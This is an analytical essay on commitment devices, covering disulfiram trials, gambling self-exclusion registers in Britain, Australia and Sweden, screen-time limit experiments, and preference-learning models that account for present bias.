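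Selection into trials is a further problem. *Pharmacoprophylaxis of alcohol dependence* collects evidence that patients who are older, socially stable and highly motivated seem likelier to do well on disulfiram, so good results in a clinic that attracts them may be due as much to the patients as to the drug. Randomisation removes this bias from comparisons between groups, but it can exclude the people who most want to be bound. Skinner and colleagues describe a trial by Ulrichsen and others in which 158 patients declined to take part, 63 of them because they wanted disulfiram and might not have been given it. The 39 who enrolled had accepted an even chance of going without. Among them, 26 per cent of those given disulfiram stayed abstinent, compared with 20 per cent of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Those 63 who declined gave clearer evidence of wanting the drug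 than anyone who enrolled, but the trial did not record whether it helped them.

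## Records of gambling self-exclusion schemes

A gambler who signs up for a five-year ban decides only once, unlike a patient on disulfiram, who has to keep choosing to take the drug. National self-exclusion registers record hundreds of thousands of these decisions, far more than any trial of a commitment device. But someone can stay on a register for years without making another decision, and the registers contain almost no information about gambling during the ban.

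### From sign-up to expiry

To join Britain's GAMSTOP, a UK resident enters personal details online and picks a minimum term. The scheme then checks the person's identity, which takes a few minutes according to GAMSTOP's *History*. Australia's BetStop, which opened in August 2023, asks for a mobile phone, an email address and an official document such as a passport, according to its *What to expect*. To protect privacy, BetStop has each bookmaker submit its own customers' details and tells it which ones match an entry, rather than sending out a list of names. The bookmaker must then close those customers' accounts and refund their balances.

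Matching gamblers to the register often goes wrong. *Report of the Statutory Review of BetStop* (Eccles, 2025) describes failures when a gambler's details on the register differ from those the bookmaker holds, because one set is out of date or the name is spelled differently, such as John and Jon. Software that accepts near matches catches some of these cases. Asking for more documents at sign-up would catch others, but Eccles warns against slowing registration, since many people register at a vulnerable moment and want help immediately.

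Sweden's gambling regulator runs the Spelpaus scheme, which covers venues as well as websites. The three schemes differ most in how a ban ends.

| | GAMSTOP (Britain) | BetStop (Australia) | Spelpaus (Sweden) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers | licensed online gambling | licensed online and phone betting | licensed gambling that requires registration, online and in venues |
| Terms | six months, one year or five years | three months to a lifetime | one, three or six months, or until further notice |
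| Early exit | none | after three months, with conditions | none, but users can end an indefinite ban after a year |
| When the term ends | the ban continues for seven years unless the user phones | the ban ends, after a warning | a fixed ban ends; an indefinite one continues until the user ends it |

### Who signs up, and when

Most people who sign up seem to be in serious trouble. ACMA's *National Self-exclusion Register research* (2025), a survey for the Australian regulator, classified 55 per cent of BetStop registrants as problem gamblers and another 14 per cent as at moderate risk. Among GAMSTOP users in a 2024 survey reported by SBC News (2025), 85 per cent said their finances had been bad before they joined, and 60 per cent said the same of their relationships with friends and family. Their main reasons for joining were to stop gambling online, regain control of their lives and control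 their spending.

Findings from other countries are similar. *International Prevalence of Self-exclusion From Gambling* (Bijker, Booth and colleagues, 2023) summarizes earlier work in which money problems were the main motive, and other motives included regaining control and reducing conflict with people close to the gambler. "Reducing conflict" could describe a man who is ashamed of lying to his wife or one whose wife has told him to register or move out. A survey that offers it as a single answer can't distinguish between the two, so the share of people who sign up under pressure remains unknown.

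GGB News' *GAMSTOP Evaluation Proves Self-Exclusion a Success* reports that an earlier evaluation of the scheme, with more than 3,300 users, found financial losses to be the most important trigger for signing up. During the 2026 World Cup, registrations typically fell while England were playing and rose afterwards, especially on the next working day (GAMSTOP, 2026). The scheme's head of external affairs suggests that people were reflecting on their gambling once the match was over. Some of them had presumably just lost a bet, and remorse after a loss can be as temporary as excitement before a match. Reasons to distrust a choice made with a betting app open therefore don't automatically justify trusting one made the morning after a bad defeat.

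Only 38 per cent of registrants in the Australian survey signed up right away after hearing of BetStop, and 60 per cent named an attitude that had held them back. Twenty per cent had still wanted to gamble socially, and 17 per cent had not wanted to stop completely. BetStop doesn't let users choose which bookmakers to exclude, so some people who would have preferred to gamble a little apparently accepted a total ban.

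Some entries on the registers have nothing to do with the person's own wish to gamble. About 13 per cent of the Australian registrants had not bet online or by phone in the year before they joined, and these people were more likely than regular gamblers to have joined to block marketing. In Britain, GAMSTOP Group's review of 2024 reports that some people registered a friend or relative, using that person's details. It also describes the case of Hannah, whose partner lost over £100,000 to gambling. He registered in 2021, after she had discovered a relapse. She registered too, so that he could not gamble in her name, and her entry looks the same as his.

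### How few gamblers enrol

Bijker and colleagues pooled surveys of the general population and estimated that 0.26 per cent of adults, about 1 in 400, use self-exclusion. The rate was 0.53 per cent among low-risk gamblers, 2.5 per cent among those at moderate risk and 15.2 per cent among problem gamblers. Twelve of the 15 surveys came from Australia and New Zealand, so the figures may not apply elsewhere, and most asked only about the past year. In Britain, the number of people who had ever registered with GAMSTOP passed 1 per cent of the adult population in 2024.

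The steep rise in self-exclusion with the severity of gambling problems is some evidence that the people who sign up have a real problem to solve. Valuation errors alone would not obviously produce this rise, since there is no reason to expect problem gamblers to make such errors nearly thirty times as often as low-risk gamblers.

About six in seven problem gamblers had not excluded themselves, but many may never have heard of the option. Bijker and colleagues found that only about 11 per cent of people knew such schemes existed. Even in Australia, where the law requires bookmakers to promote BetStop, only a third of people who had placed a bet in the past year had heard of it, according to Eccles. Shame and cumbersome sign-up deter others. Venue schemes have traditionally required gamblers to register in person, sometimes at each venue separately, and to provide a photograph.

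### Staying without deciding

GAMSTOP counted 614,738 people as currently excluded in July 2026. More than half had chosen the five-year term, and about one in four had chosen six months. These choices are more informative than the total because each person made one. The Gambling Commission's *Self-exclusions from April 2025 to 2026* explains that official counts of active exclusions include people whose minimum term is over but who have not asked to leave.

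One in four of 614,738 people, or about 154,000, have a six-month term. GAMSTOP has never registered more than 12,236 people in a month, so fewer than 73,500 can have joined in the previous six months. Even if all of them had chosen the shortest term, about 80,000 others would be past the end of theirs, apart from perhaps 20,000 who had left and come back. Since most new users choose longer terms, probably more than 100,000 people have stayed past the end of their term when they could have left by making a phone call.

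Some people who remain excluded after their minimum term are no doubt glad of the ban. Others may not know that they could end it, because GAMSTOP doesn't contact users when the term expires, according to its page *How will I know when my exclusion period has expired?* The records show an active exclusion whether a person has forgotten about the ban, has lost interest in gambling or dreads being able to gamble again.

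BetStop warns people before their term expires, asks whether they want to extend it, and removes them if they do nothing, whereas GAMSTOP keeps them excluded. According to ACMA's *BetStop* statistics, 40,160 of the 65,430 people who had registered (61 per cent) were still excluded on 30 June 2026, less than three years after the scheme opened. At the end of 2024, more than six years after it opened, GAMSTOP still excluded 88 per cent of everyone who had ever registered. Some of the difference comes from the length of the terms on offer, and much of the rest probably comes from the defaults, so it is poor evidence that British gamblers are more determined than Australian ones.

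Since December 2024, inertia has had an even stronger effect on some British users. Those who choose five years can now opt for automatic renewal, which starts another five-year term each time one ends until the user opts out. Retail Times reports that some users would have chosen a lifetime ban if GAMSTOP had offered one. Choosing renewal is therefore good evidence of how someone felt when he signed up, but the renewal itself won't be evidence of what he wants five years later. If he has forgotten about it, he will be unable to leave for another five years, whereas under the ordinary option he could have left by phone. GAMSTOP reduces this risk by emailing five-year users every 15 months if they have agreed to receive emails.

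Thirty-eight per cent of under-25s choose a six-month exclusion, a higher share than among other users. GAMSTOP interprets this as preventive use. These users may also resemble the slightly overconfident gamblers in Heidhues and Kőszegi's theory, who choose the mildest restriction they think will work. For people whose problem is impulsive betting, the seven-year extension may also be quite effective, even though they could end it with a phone call.

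### Leaving and coming back

Leaving a register and then rejoining is much better evidence that someone wants the ban. GAMSTOP doesn't routinely publish how many people do this, but GAMSTOP (2025), a newsletter for gambling companies, reports 20,626 registrations, 9,980 removals and 7,508 "reinstations" in the second quarter of 2025. It doesn't define "removals" or "reinstations".

The "quarter" seems to have lasted only two months. Track360's *Responsible Gambling Statistics 2026* (2026) gives 10,281 registrations for April and the newsletter gives 10,345 for May, which add up to exactly 20,626. So each month about 5,000 people were leaving and about 3,750 were being "reinstated".

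The totals suggest that reinstated people were former users who had come back, rather than current users who had renewed a ban that was still running. Between the end of 2024 and the newsletter, about five months later, the number of people who had ever registered rose by 49,211 and the number currently excluded rose by 41,115. If 5,000 people a month had left and none had returned, the number excluded would have risen by only about 24,000. Adding 3,750 returns a month brings the expected rise to about 43,000, close to the actual rise. Renewals by people still on the register would not have raised the number excluded.

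In two months that spring, 7,508 people returned to the register, a number equal to about a tenth of the roughly 74,000 who had registered at some point and were no longer excluded. Nearly all of those 74,000 must have asked to leave, because the seven-year extension had not yet run out for anyone. This comparison is safer than dividing 7,508 by the 9,980 who left, which would suggest that three-quarters of those who leave come back. The people who returned may have left years earlier, when fewer people were leaving each month, and some may have left and returned several times.

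That is a high rate of return for people who had phoned to end their bans and then waited out a cooling-off period. Many had probably believed they could now gamble moderately or resist altogether, then found they couldn't. A request for removal is therefore weaker evidence of a settled preference for gambling than it appears, since it may show only that the person thought he no longer needed the ban. The newsletter has no information on how long people stayed away or why they returned, and some may have come back because a partner insisted.

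People on BetStop, Australia's gambling self-exclusion register, can show that they still want a ban by extending it. By the end of the register's first year, more than 14 per cent of registrants had extended or reactivated their exclusion, according to The Straight. About 40 per cent had excluded themselves for life and had nothing to extend, so the rate among the others was probably higher.

BetStop also lets registrants apply to cancel their ban after three months. An applicant must discuss the decision with a counsellor, psychologist or doctor, sign a legal declaration that he has done so, and then wait seven days. About 2 per cent of users have cancelled early. Eccles reports that people with longer bans are more likely to cancel early. The length of the ban itself explains part of this, because someone with a three-month ban has nothing left to cancel by the time he may apply, and someone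 with a six-month ban can just wait for it to end. One might take the rest as a sign that people with longer bans overcommitted in a bad moment.

Harm reduction groups told Eccles that the cancellation process had become too easy, although a week's delay and a conversation with a doctor should filter out most impulsive decisions. The regulator also reported significant harm among people who repeatedly join and leave. At the time of the review, anyone who had been on the register before could cancel without serving the three months, and Eccles recommended ending this exemption. He treats repeated joining and cancelling as a possible sign of gambling harm, which seems a more plausible explanation than careful changes of values several times a year.

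Other people also affect who stays away from gambling after a ban. BetStop users can name up to five supporters, whom the scheme notifies if they try to cancel. Users who cancelled early were less likely to have a supporter, and some people may stay on the register to avoid an awkward conversation. Bookmakers encourage people to return, and one emailed promotions to about 170 customers shortly after their bans had ended. In August 2026, Parliament banned bookmakers from sending inducements directly to former registrants for three months after they leave, according to the Australian Government (2026). If someone resumes betting the day after such an email, we can't tell whether he would have done so without it.

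### What happened to their gambling

*A Systematic Review of Land-Based Self-Exclusion Programs* (Kotter, Kräplin, Pittig and colleagues, 2018) covers 19 studies of people who had excluded themselves from casinos and other venues. Depending on the study, 13 to 81 per cent abstained from gambling afterwards, 29 to 92 per cent reduced it, and 8 to 59 per cent breached their bans. The share who met the criteria for pathological gambling was 61 to 95 per cent before exclusion and 13 to 26 per cent afterwards.

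Ranges as wide as 13 to 81 per cent partly reflect differences between the schemes. A casino that checks every visitor's identity will stop more people than one whose staff have to recognise faces from photographs, and Bijker and colleagues attribute the frequent breaches of venue bans to poor monitoring and enforcement. The studies also measure different things. "Abstinent" can mean that someone has stopped all gambling or only that they have stayed out of the casino that banned them. One study traced casino excluders in Missouri four to ten years after they enrolled, which gave them far more time to slip than a six-month follow-up would have. A low breach rate can mean that few excluded people tried to get in or that staff missed those who did.

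The 19 studies don't show that exclusion caused the fall in pathological gambling. They all observed people who had chosen to enrol, and people tend to enrol when things are unusually bad. Suppose a man's gambling losses vary from month to month and average £400, and he signs up after losing £1,200. He would probably lose about £400 the next month without a ban. Comparing the two months would make the ban appear to have cut his losses by two-thirds, even if it had no effect.

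He may also have decided to quit before he registered, in which case that decision led to both the ban and the improvement. Or he may have started counselling in the same week. In the Australian survey, 53 per cent of registrants were using some other kind of support. Comparing him with people who never enrolled doesn't solve these problems, because those people may be less troubled or less determined. A proper control group would need some willing gamblers to go without a ban, and few researchers would want to turn away a desperate person at random. They could instead offer help with registering to a random half of a bank's or clinic's customers, as the researchers in the Philippines did with locked accounts, and then follow everyone.

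Another weakness of surveys of current users is that very few people respond. For GAMSTOP's 2024 evaluation, the research company Ipsos invited 175,000 users, and 4,651 responded. Three-quarters of respondents said they no longer gambled online, and 78 per cent said the scheme had delivered what they hoped for. In Australia, only 381 of the 12,876 people invited took part, and the invitations went only to the third or so of registrants who had agreed to let researchers contact them. Of those who took part, 96 per cent had cut down or stopped online and phone betting, and 81 per cent had found the register fairly or very helpful.

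The people who reply to surveys about self-exclusion are probably the ones who are doing well. In the Australian survey, 3.5 per cent of current registrants responded but only 1.3 per cent of former ones, so just 41 people could describe life after the ban. About 24 per cent of respondents had named a supporter, compared with roughly 10 per cent of active users on the register. The researchers weighted the answers by age and region, but that can't correct for this kind of difference.

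Unlike the records, the users' accounts describe how people feel about their own desires. One GAMSTOP user said he hardly looked at horse racing any more and no longer felt the urge to gamble. Another said that betting had taken all the enjoyment out of football and that he now loved it again. The scheme chose to publish these testimonials, so they don't show how common such changes are. But they suggest that for some people the ban eventually changed what they wanted, as well as keeping them away from betting sites.

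### Why people gamble despite a ban

The simplest way to breach an online ban is to use a site that ignores it. In the Ipsos survey, 8 per cent of respondents had used unlicensed or illegal sites. In a study by the organisation Deal Me Out, 67 per cent had used such sites to get round GAMSTOP. That study surveyed 100 people who had experienced gambling addiction and had already used the black market, so it shows why such people use these sites, but it doesn't show how many GAMSTOP users do. The 8 per cent figure may be too low, since people who are evading their bans have little reason to answer the scheme's questionnaire.

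People can also move their gambling to places the ban doesn't cover. After joining BetStop, 16 per cent of registrants bet more in person on sports or racing, and 4 per cent started betting in person. This isn't a breach, so the records of a purely online ban will make these people look more restrained than they are.

Sometimes the gambling company is at fault when an excluded customer can still gamble. *BetStop failures put Palmerbet's self exclusion controls under scrutiny* (Evans, 2026) reports that the Australian bookmaker Palmerbet supplied inaccurate details for an excluded customer, who therefore had access to its services for another 18 months. *Dabble fined in Australia for gambling self-exclusion breaches* (Dawson, 2026) reports that another bookmaker, Dabble, paid a penalty of A$1.07 million for breaking the self-exclusion rules. A customer who opens an old app on impulse and finds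 that it still works has gambled while excluded, and so has one who registers under a false name, but the second customer had to plan and had more chances to stop.

If the gambling companies met their obligations under the scheme and a self-excluded man gambled anyway, there are three main ways to interpret it. He may have registered only to satisfy someone else, without ever meaning to stop. He may have meant to stop but given in to temptation. Or he may have meant to stop when he registered and later changed his mind.

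Insincerity surely explains some breaches, since registration is free and families do apply pressure. But it explains the terms people choose less well. A man who only wanted to placate his wife could pick six months, yet more than half of GAMSTOP's users register for five years. Some spouses may have overseen the choice, but this is unlikely to have happened with 300,000 people.

GAMSTOP users in Britain who no longer want their bans have to wait them out or break them, so a change of mind is harder to rule out there than in Australia, where BetStop users can apply to cancel. Few have done so, which suggests that lasting changes of mind are fairly uncommon during a ban. The comparison is imperfect because many Australian bans are short enough to wait out, and people who no longer care about their bans may use an unlicensed site rather than talk to a doctor.

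The theory of present bias predicts that people will give in to temptation. Deb, whose story appears in GAMSTOP Group's review, signed up for five years after bankruptcy, divorce and a suicide attempt. She tried to get round the ban but couldn't. She renewed it as soon as it ended, and now calls it the best thing that could have happened to her. An observer who saw only her attempts to gamble would have concluded that she wanted to be let back in. Deb isn't a typical user, since she now works in gambling recovery and GAMSTOP selected her story, but the thousands of people who rejoined the scheme in the spring of 2025 suggest that she isn't a rare exception.

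For problem gamblers, giving in is probably the best default explanation of a breach, though what they do next may point to a different one, as it could for the Philippine savers. The registers record some later steps, such as renewals and removals, but miss most breaches because unlicensed sites don't report to GAMSTOP. If the British gambler bets on an unlicensed site every night in the second year of his ban, his entry will look the same as that of a man who has not bet since he signed.

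## Field experiments with screen-time limits and website blockers

A phone, unlike a gambling register, can record what its owner does after he restricts himself, including each time he gets past a limit and which apps he opens instead. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) used such records in *Digital Addiction* to estimate how much social media use comes from failures of self-control.

### A limit and a bonus

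Allcott and colleagues recruited American adults in spring 2020 through Facebook and Instagram advertisements that did not mention phones. Participants installed an Android app called Phone Dashboard, which recorded what was on the screen every five seconds. The 1,933 people in the main analysis used their phones for an average of 333 minutes a day. They spent 153 of those minutes on the apps the experiment targeted, which were Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. The researchers excluded volunteers who already used another app to limit their phone use, so the sample lacks people who had restricted themselves unprompted.

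Allcott and colleagues let a random 60 per cent of participants set a daily time limit for each app. When the time ran out, the phone blocked the app. Most people could "snooze" the block to get extra minutes after a randomly assigned delay of 0, 2, 5 or 20 minutes, but a fifth of the group could not snooze. New limits took effect the next day. The researchers explain in the plan they wrote before the results came in that a limit therefore shows what someone wants for later, because setting it does not restrict their use that day.

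Separately, a random quarter of participants could earn $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use of the six apps over three weeks. They learned about this bonus three weeks before it began.

One offer tests for habit and the other for a self-control problem. Economists call app use a habit when using an app today increases the desire to use it tomorrow, which need not be a problem for someone who is happy with their habits. People have a self-control problem when they use the app more than they would have chosen in advance. Habit is the likely explanation if people who were paid to cut down still use the app less after the payments stop, while choosing to limit tomorrow's use without any reward points to a self-control problem.

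Both effects appeared. The bonus cut use of the six apps by 56 minutes a day, or 39 per cent. Daily use was still 19 minutes lower in the three weeks after the payments stopped and 12 minutes lower in the three weeks after that. The limits cut use by 22 minutes a day, or 16 per cent, over twelve weeks. Participants spent the time freed by the bonus differently from the time freed by the limits.

| Change in minutes a day | Limits | Bonus, while it ran |
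|---|---|---|
| The six apps on the phone | −22 | −56 |
| Other apps on the phone | +12 | no detectable change |
| The six apps on other devices, by participants' own estimates | +4 | −8 |

The limits reduced time on the six apps, but people spent more than half of the saved time on other apps, which they had been less likely to restrict. If a woman limits Facebook and then plays a game instead, her limit alone doesn't show whether she wanted less Facebook in particular or less time on her phone overall.

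### How many people wanted the limits

About 89 per cent of those offered limits set one strict enough to have shortened their earlier use, and 78 per cent still had one in the final three weeks. Take-up was far higher than for locked savings or smoking deposits, but setting a limit was free, and the researchers' surveys guided people through it. Before the offer, only 23 per cent had been moderately or very interested in limits, and 34 per cent had not been interested at all. Since only about 11 per cent never set a strict limit, at least about two-thirds of the uninterested group must have set one. A limit counted as strict even if it would have shortened use on only one day.

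The fact that people kept their limits is better evidence, because a limit that interrupts someone every evening is harder to forget than being on a gambling register. Participants could switch the limits off permanently, but only about 4 per cent did. At the start, people said they would ideally have used their phones 19 per cent less on average, and the limits narrowed this gap between actual and ideal use by about 5 percentage points.

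Two features of the experiment weaken the evidence about what people would pay to keep the limits. After three weeks with the limits, participants chose between keeping them for another three weeks and giving them up for various sums. On average, they were willing to forgo $4.20 to keep them. But the sums ran from $20 down to minus $1, so people who answered at random would have appeared to value the limits at nearly $10. The researchers also carried out the choices of only 0.2 per cent of participants, which gave participants little practical reason to think hard about their answers.

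Allcott and colleagues argue that valuation errors are less of a concern here than in the gym experiment, partly because people kept their limits for weeks. In their appendix, they report a correlation of 0.47 between the strictness of people's limits and a behaviour change premium like the one Carrera and colleagues used. Among gym members, the premium had barely predicted who would sign a contract. Some of the 0.47 correlation may be due to heavy users having more minutes to cut, and strictness had a correlation of only about 0.2 with people's stated wish to use their phones less. Still, the limits seem to be a better indicator of who wants help than the gym contracts were.

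### From 22 minutes to 31 per cent

Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems cause 31 per cent of the use they studied, about twice the reduction they observed when people had limits. Their model assumes that temptation makes an hour on the apps seem more valuable in the moment than it did in advance. Paying people $2.50 for each hour they cut reduced use by 56 minutes a day, and the limits reduced it by 24.3 minutes a day in their first three weeks. If the reduction in use is proportional to the payment, temptation has the same effect as a subsidy of 2.50 × 24.3 / 56, or about $1.09 an hour.

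Habit then multiplies the effect. Given how the bonus's effect faded, the model implies that a lasting cut of one minute a day reduces later demand by about 0.49 minutes, which lowers demand again, and so on. The total effect is 24.3 / (1 − 0.49), or about 48 minutes, which is 31 per cent of 153.

If habit worked this way, the effect of the limits should have grown over the twelve weeks, but it shrank slightly, to 19 minutes in the last week. Allcott and colleagues acknowledge the conflict and suggest that people lost motivation, or that habits respond differently to limits than to money. Other assumptions may make the estimate too low. The model assumes the limits removed all temptation, which is unlikely because people could snooze them, and other methods give values for the temptation as high as $3 an hour. The fall of 16 per cent is therefore much more certain than the estimate of 31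 per cent.

The effect of self-control problems also varies widely around the average. In a later policy brief, Allcott and colleagues estimate that these problems add less than 10 minutes a day to app use for 22 per cent of people and more than 100 minutes for 13 per cent. A software designer who assumed that everybody wanted to use these apps 31 per cent less would misjudge both groups. Allcott and colleagues also note that short videos have become much more popular since 2020, which may have changed the size of the problem.

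### What people expected of themselves

Participants without limits or a bonus repeatedly underestimated how much they would use the six apps, even though the researchers had just told them their recent use. The error was small, about 6 minutes a day. In the model, this means people foresaw about three-quarters of their temptation, whereas the gym members had foreseen only about a third of their shortfall in self-control.

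People also predicted the effects of the bonus well. They expected it to cut their use by 52 minutes, close to the actual 56, and knew that some of the reduction would last. Yet they hardly acted on this knowledge. Weakening the habit in advance would have made the bonus easier to earn, and the model predicts a cut of about 16 minutes a day before the payments began. In the last ten days or so of the wait, people cut only about 2. People can evidently understand a habit and still not prepare for it, so a failure to take precautions is weak evidence that someone sees no problem.

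### Chosen, imposed and easily dismissed blocks

In an earlier experiment with softer limits, *The Behavioral Economics of Social Media* (Hoong, 2019), Hoong recruited 629 people on Facebook and encouraged some of them to set voluntary limits. They used their phones and Facebook less, and the fall in Facebook use lasted for at least a month. Hoong also asked people to review their Facebook privacy settings. They changed few settings but also used Facebook less, even though nobody had restricted them. A fall in use after an intervention therefore doesn't prove that people had lacked self-control. Some may just have been thinking about Facebook more critically.

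A blocker might help people who would never have switched it on. In *Online Distractions, Website Blockers, and Economic Productivity*, Marotta and Acquisti (2017) gave a blocking app called Freedom to 455 people who did small paid jobs online. For one group, the app blocked Facebook and YouTube for six hours every weekday. A second group could choose what to block and when, and a third had the app installed but inactive. In the first week of blocking, compared with the inactive group, hourly earnings rose by about 25 per cent in the group with the fixed block and by a statistically insignificant 7 per cent in the group that chose its own settings.

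Marotta and Acquisti conclude that the second group, who chose their own blocks, failed to commit themselves. About 30 per cent never used the blocker, and the rest averaged only 1.5 hours a day. Some said they had set short blocks to avoid being away from their favourite sites for long. But in the second week, the estimated gains were about 24 per cent in the group with imposed blocks and 22 per cent in the group that chose, although the 22 per cent estimate was too imprecise to rule out no gain. The evidence that people choose badly for themselves is therefore weaker than the conclusion suggests.

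Even a clear difference in earnings would not show that the workers wanted a stricter block. Some may have preferred a break on Facebook to the extra pay of about 80 cents an hour. Marotta and Acquisti take the low dropout rate in the imposed group as a sign that workers didn't dislike the app, but quitting a paid study is a much bigger step than not using an app.

In later trials, stricter or imposed limits did not consistently work better. In *Less Is Not Always More*, a trial with 217 Americans, a complete block on social media reduced the time people spent working, while a partial block increased it. ScienceAlert reports a 2026 experiment with 149 volunteers in which screen time fell further among people who chose their own goals. Zimmermann and Sobolev found in *Digital Strategies for Screen Time Reduction* that self-set limits were less effective and slower to work than turning the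 screen grey, which doesn't restrict use.

Techno Sapiens' *Are screen time limits backfiring?* describes experiments in which people who set a limit spent more time on a site than people who set none, unless the limit was very low. Someone who limits himself to two hours of Instagram may treat the limit as a target, so a generous limit is poor evidence that he wants to restrain himself.

Timko and Adena (2026), in *The impact of behavioral design and users' choice on smartphone app usage*, found that features intended to hold attention doubled the time people spent on an app. When users could easily adjust those features, they spent less time on the app and were willing to pay more for it. This is a problem for any platform that treats time spent as a measure of what users want, an assumption Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) criticise in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users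 Want*.

### Two weeks without the internet

In *Blocking mobile internet on smartphones improves sustained attention*, Castelo, Kushlev and colleagues (2025) tested a much broader restriction by asking 467 people to block all internet access on their phones for two weeks. They too used Freedom, which continuously checked whether the block was active, according to Hersko in *Two-week smartphone internet block unlocks health benefits, study finds*. Well-being, mental health and sustained attention improved, and the researchers compared the gain in attention to being ten years younger.

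Healio's *Blocking internet on mobile devices improves well-being, mental health* (2025) reports that 91 per cent of participants improved on at least one of the three outcomes. Chance alone could produce a similar figure. If each outcome were equally likely to rise or fall, independently of the others, 87.5 per cent of people would improve on at least one. The average changes are better evidence of a benefit, though participants knew what the study was about, which may have affected their answers.

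Ferdinand notes that those who kept the block on for at least ten days already had better mental health and attention than the others before they started. As with the men who took their tablets in the Veterans Administration trial, adherence may partly reflect how well people were already doing, so giving up doesn't show that someone wanted the block less.

Castelo and colleagues report that average daily screen time in the group that blocked first fell from 314 to 161 minutes, then rose to 265 after the block ended. About two-thirds of the reduction disappeared within weeks. Some people may have given in to temptation, while others may have missed having maps and email. Allcott and colleagues let people limit one app and keep the rest, so these limits can reveal more about what people want to avoid.

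### When someone overrides a limit

If Allcott and colleagues' participants had obeyed every limit and otherwise used their phones as before, they would have cut their use by 53 minutes a day across all apps. Use of the six main apps fell by only 22 minutes, mainly because people snoozed their limits. The researchers included the snooze option so that people could restrain themselves and stay flexible. In the casino example, a small fine kept the gambler at home on ordinary nights but still let him go out on special ones. A 20-minute wait can work in the same way, so a snooze isn't always a failure of self-control.

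A woman who limits Facebook to 30 minutes a day might override the limit one night to arrange a funeral with relatives, or to scroll through videos she will regret watching. Her behaviour before and after the override may help to show which reason she had, as it may with a missed savings instalment.

A user who asks for more time, waits 20 minutes and comes back is less likely to be acting on impulse than one whose app reopens at once. If she never comes back, the urge has probably passed. Counting overrides at each delay is less useful, because a long wait also discourages deliberate exceptions that aren't worth 20 minutes. Allcott and colleagues left their comparison of the delays to a separate paper. Grüning and Popova (2025), in *Mindless Entry or Timeless Engagement?*, have registered an experiment that compares a delay before an app opens with a delay after a set time, which could help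 distinguish people who open an app without thinking from people who can't stop using it.

The Phone Dashboard app had people enter how many extra minutes they wanted when they overrode a limit. If a user asks for ten minutes and stops after ten, she seems to have had a purpose. If she asks for five minutes six times in a row, she has probably misjudged each time how much more she would want. The time of day helps explain an override only when compared with her usual routine. Overrides at one in the morning suggest a lapse if she has said she wants to sleep by eleven, but not if she works nights.

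A user's later changes to her limit may be the most informative. Present bias gives her no reason to raise it, because the change doesn't start until the next day. A higher limit is therefore better evidence than repeated snoozes that she has changed her mind, although while scrolling she may overestimate how much she will want Facebook tomorrow. If she lowers the limit the morning after an override, she probably regards the override as a lapse. If she deletes the limit, she may no longer want restraint, or she may have decided that this tool doesn't work for her.

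Allcott and colleagues texted participants questions such as whether they had used their phones longer than intended in the past 24 hours. Matching the answers to the previous day's overrides of their screen-time limits would show which overrides people regretted. But regretting an evening on Facebook does not show that a person disowns her desire for it. Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, is interested in conflicts in which people do disown their desires.

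These clues help little when a limit takes one tap to set and one tap to dismiss. She may have set it in a moment of resolve that soon passed, and she may dismiss it as automatically as she opens the app. But such limits can still affect behaviour. Bettega, Crosetto and colleagues (2024) ran an online gambling-like game with 1,527 people and found that asking them to set a limit reduced their risk-taking even when the limit turned out not to be binding. Making it binding reduced risk-taking only slightly further. If the woman regularly closes Facebook when the reminder appears, she is choosing to stop when one tap would let her continue, which a gambler whose ban works cannot do.

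## What preference-learning algorithms infer from self-binding

When a woman limits her time on Facebook and then overrides the limit, a friend can guess that she wants to use it less and sometimes gives in. An algorithm can infer this only if its behavioural model allows for people who plan one thing and do another. Evans and colleagues built such a model in 2015 and tested it on simulated people walking to lunch.

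### A detour around the donut shop

In their model, an outcome d steps away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its full value, where k measures how steeply the person discounts the future. With k at 1, a meal one step away keeps half its value and a meal nine steps away keeps a tenth. Under this rule, as with Laibson's β, people reverse their plans as a temptation gets close. The modeled person also makes random mistakes, choosing each action with probability proportional to exp(α × V), where V is the action's expected value after discounting and α measures how reliably she chooses. If α is zero she acts at random, and if it is very large she almost always does what seems best at the time.

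Two characters, Alice and Beth, would rather eat at a vegetarian café than a donut shop, but the shortest route to the café passes a donut shop. Alice is naive, so she takes the short route and goes into the donut shop. Beth, who is sophisticated, takes a longer route that avoids the shop and gets to the café.

An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose k is 1, the café is worth 27 and a donut is worth 10. The short route to the café takes six steps and passes a donut shop after four. The long route takes eight steps. Another donut shop is three steps from the start in a different direction.

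| Option | Value at the start | Value at the donut shop's door |
|---|---|---|
| Café by the short route | 27/7 = 3.9 | 27/3 = 9 |
| Café by the long route | 27/9 = 3.0 | – |
| Donut from the nearer shop | 10/4 = 2.5 | – |
| Donut from the shop on the way | 10/5 = 2.0 | 10 |

Alice sets off for the café because its value to her, 3.9, is the highest of her options, but at the donut shop's door the donut is worth 10 and the café only 9. Beth knows that if she takes the short route she will end up with a donut, which is worth 2.0 to her now. The long route is worth 3.0 and the nearer donut shop 2.5, so she takes the long route.

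Her detour is a commitment device, because she walks the two extra steps only to keep a temptation out of reach. A learner that assumes people choose rationally except for random slips can't explain this route. A rational person who preferred the café would take the short route, and one who preferred donuts would go to the nearer shop. The gambler's ban is hard to explain for the same reason.

Evans and colleagues' algorithm starts with a large set of possible people, all treated as equally likely. They differ in what they value, which restaurants they believe are open, how steeply they discount, how reliably they choose, and whether they are consistent, naive or sophisticated. The algorithm calculates how probable the observed route would be for each person, then raises or lowers that person's probability. It estimates preferences and biases together, so researchers don't have to specify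 in advance that Beth has a self-control problem. From Alice's route, it infers that she either chooses very unreliably or is naive. If she is naive, she must value the café more than a donut, since she set out for it, but not by enough to walk past the donut shop.

### Two donuts and one café

Evans and colleagues also had the algorithm infer a person's preference from three lunches. He ate donuts twice and went to the café once, taking Beth's detour. The algorithm gave a probability of 0.59 that he preferred the café. A version that didn't allow for time inconsistency inferred that he preferred donuts and treated the detour as a random mistake. One detour can outweigh two donuts because temptation can lead someone who prefers the café to eat donuts, but someone who prefers donuts would walk the long way to a café only by mistake. The probability that he prefers the café rises above 0.59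 if the algorithm starts with a higher prior probability that people choose reliably.

"Prefers" here means that the café has the higher value before any discounting. The model therefore assumes that what a person wants from a distance is what he really wants. However many donuts he ate, the algorithm could never infer that the mistake was his plan at home rather than his choice at the shop door.

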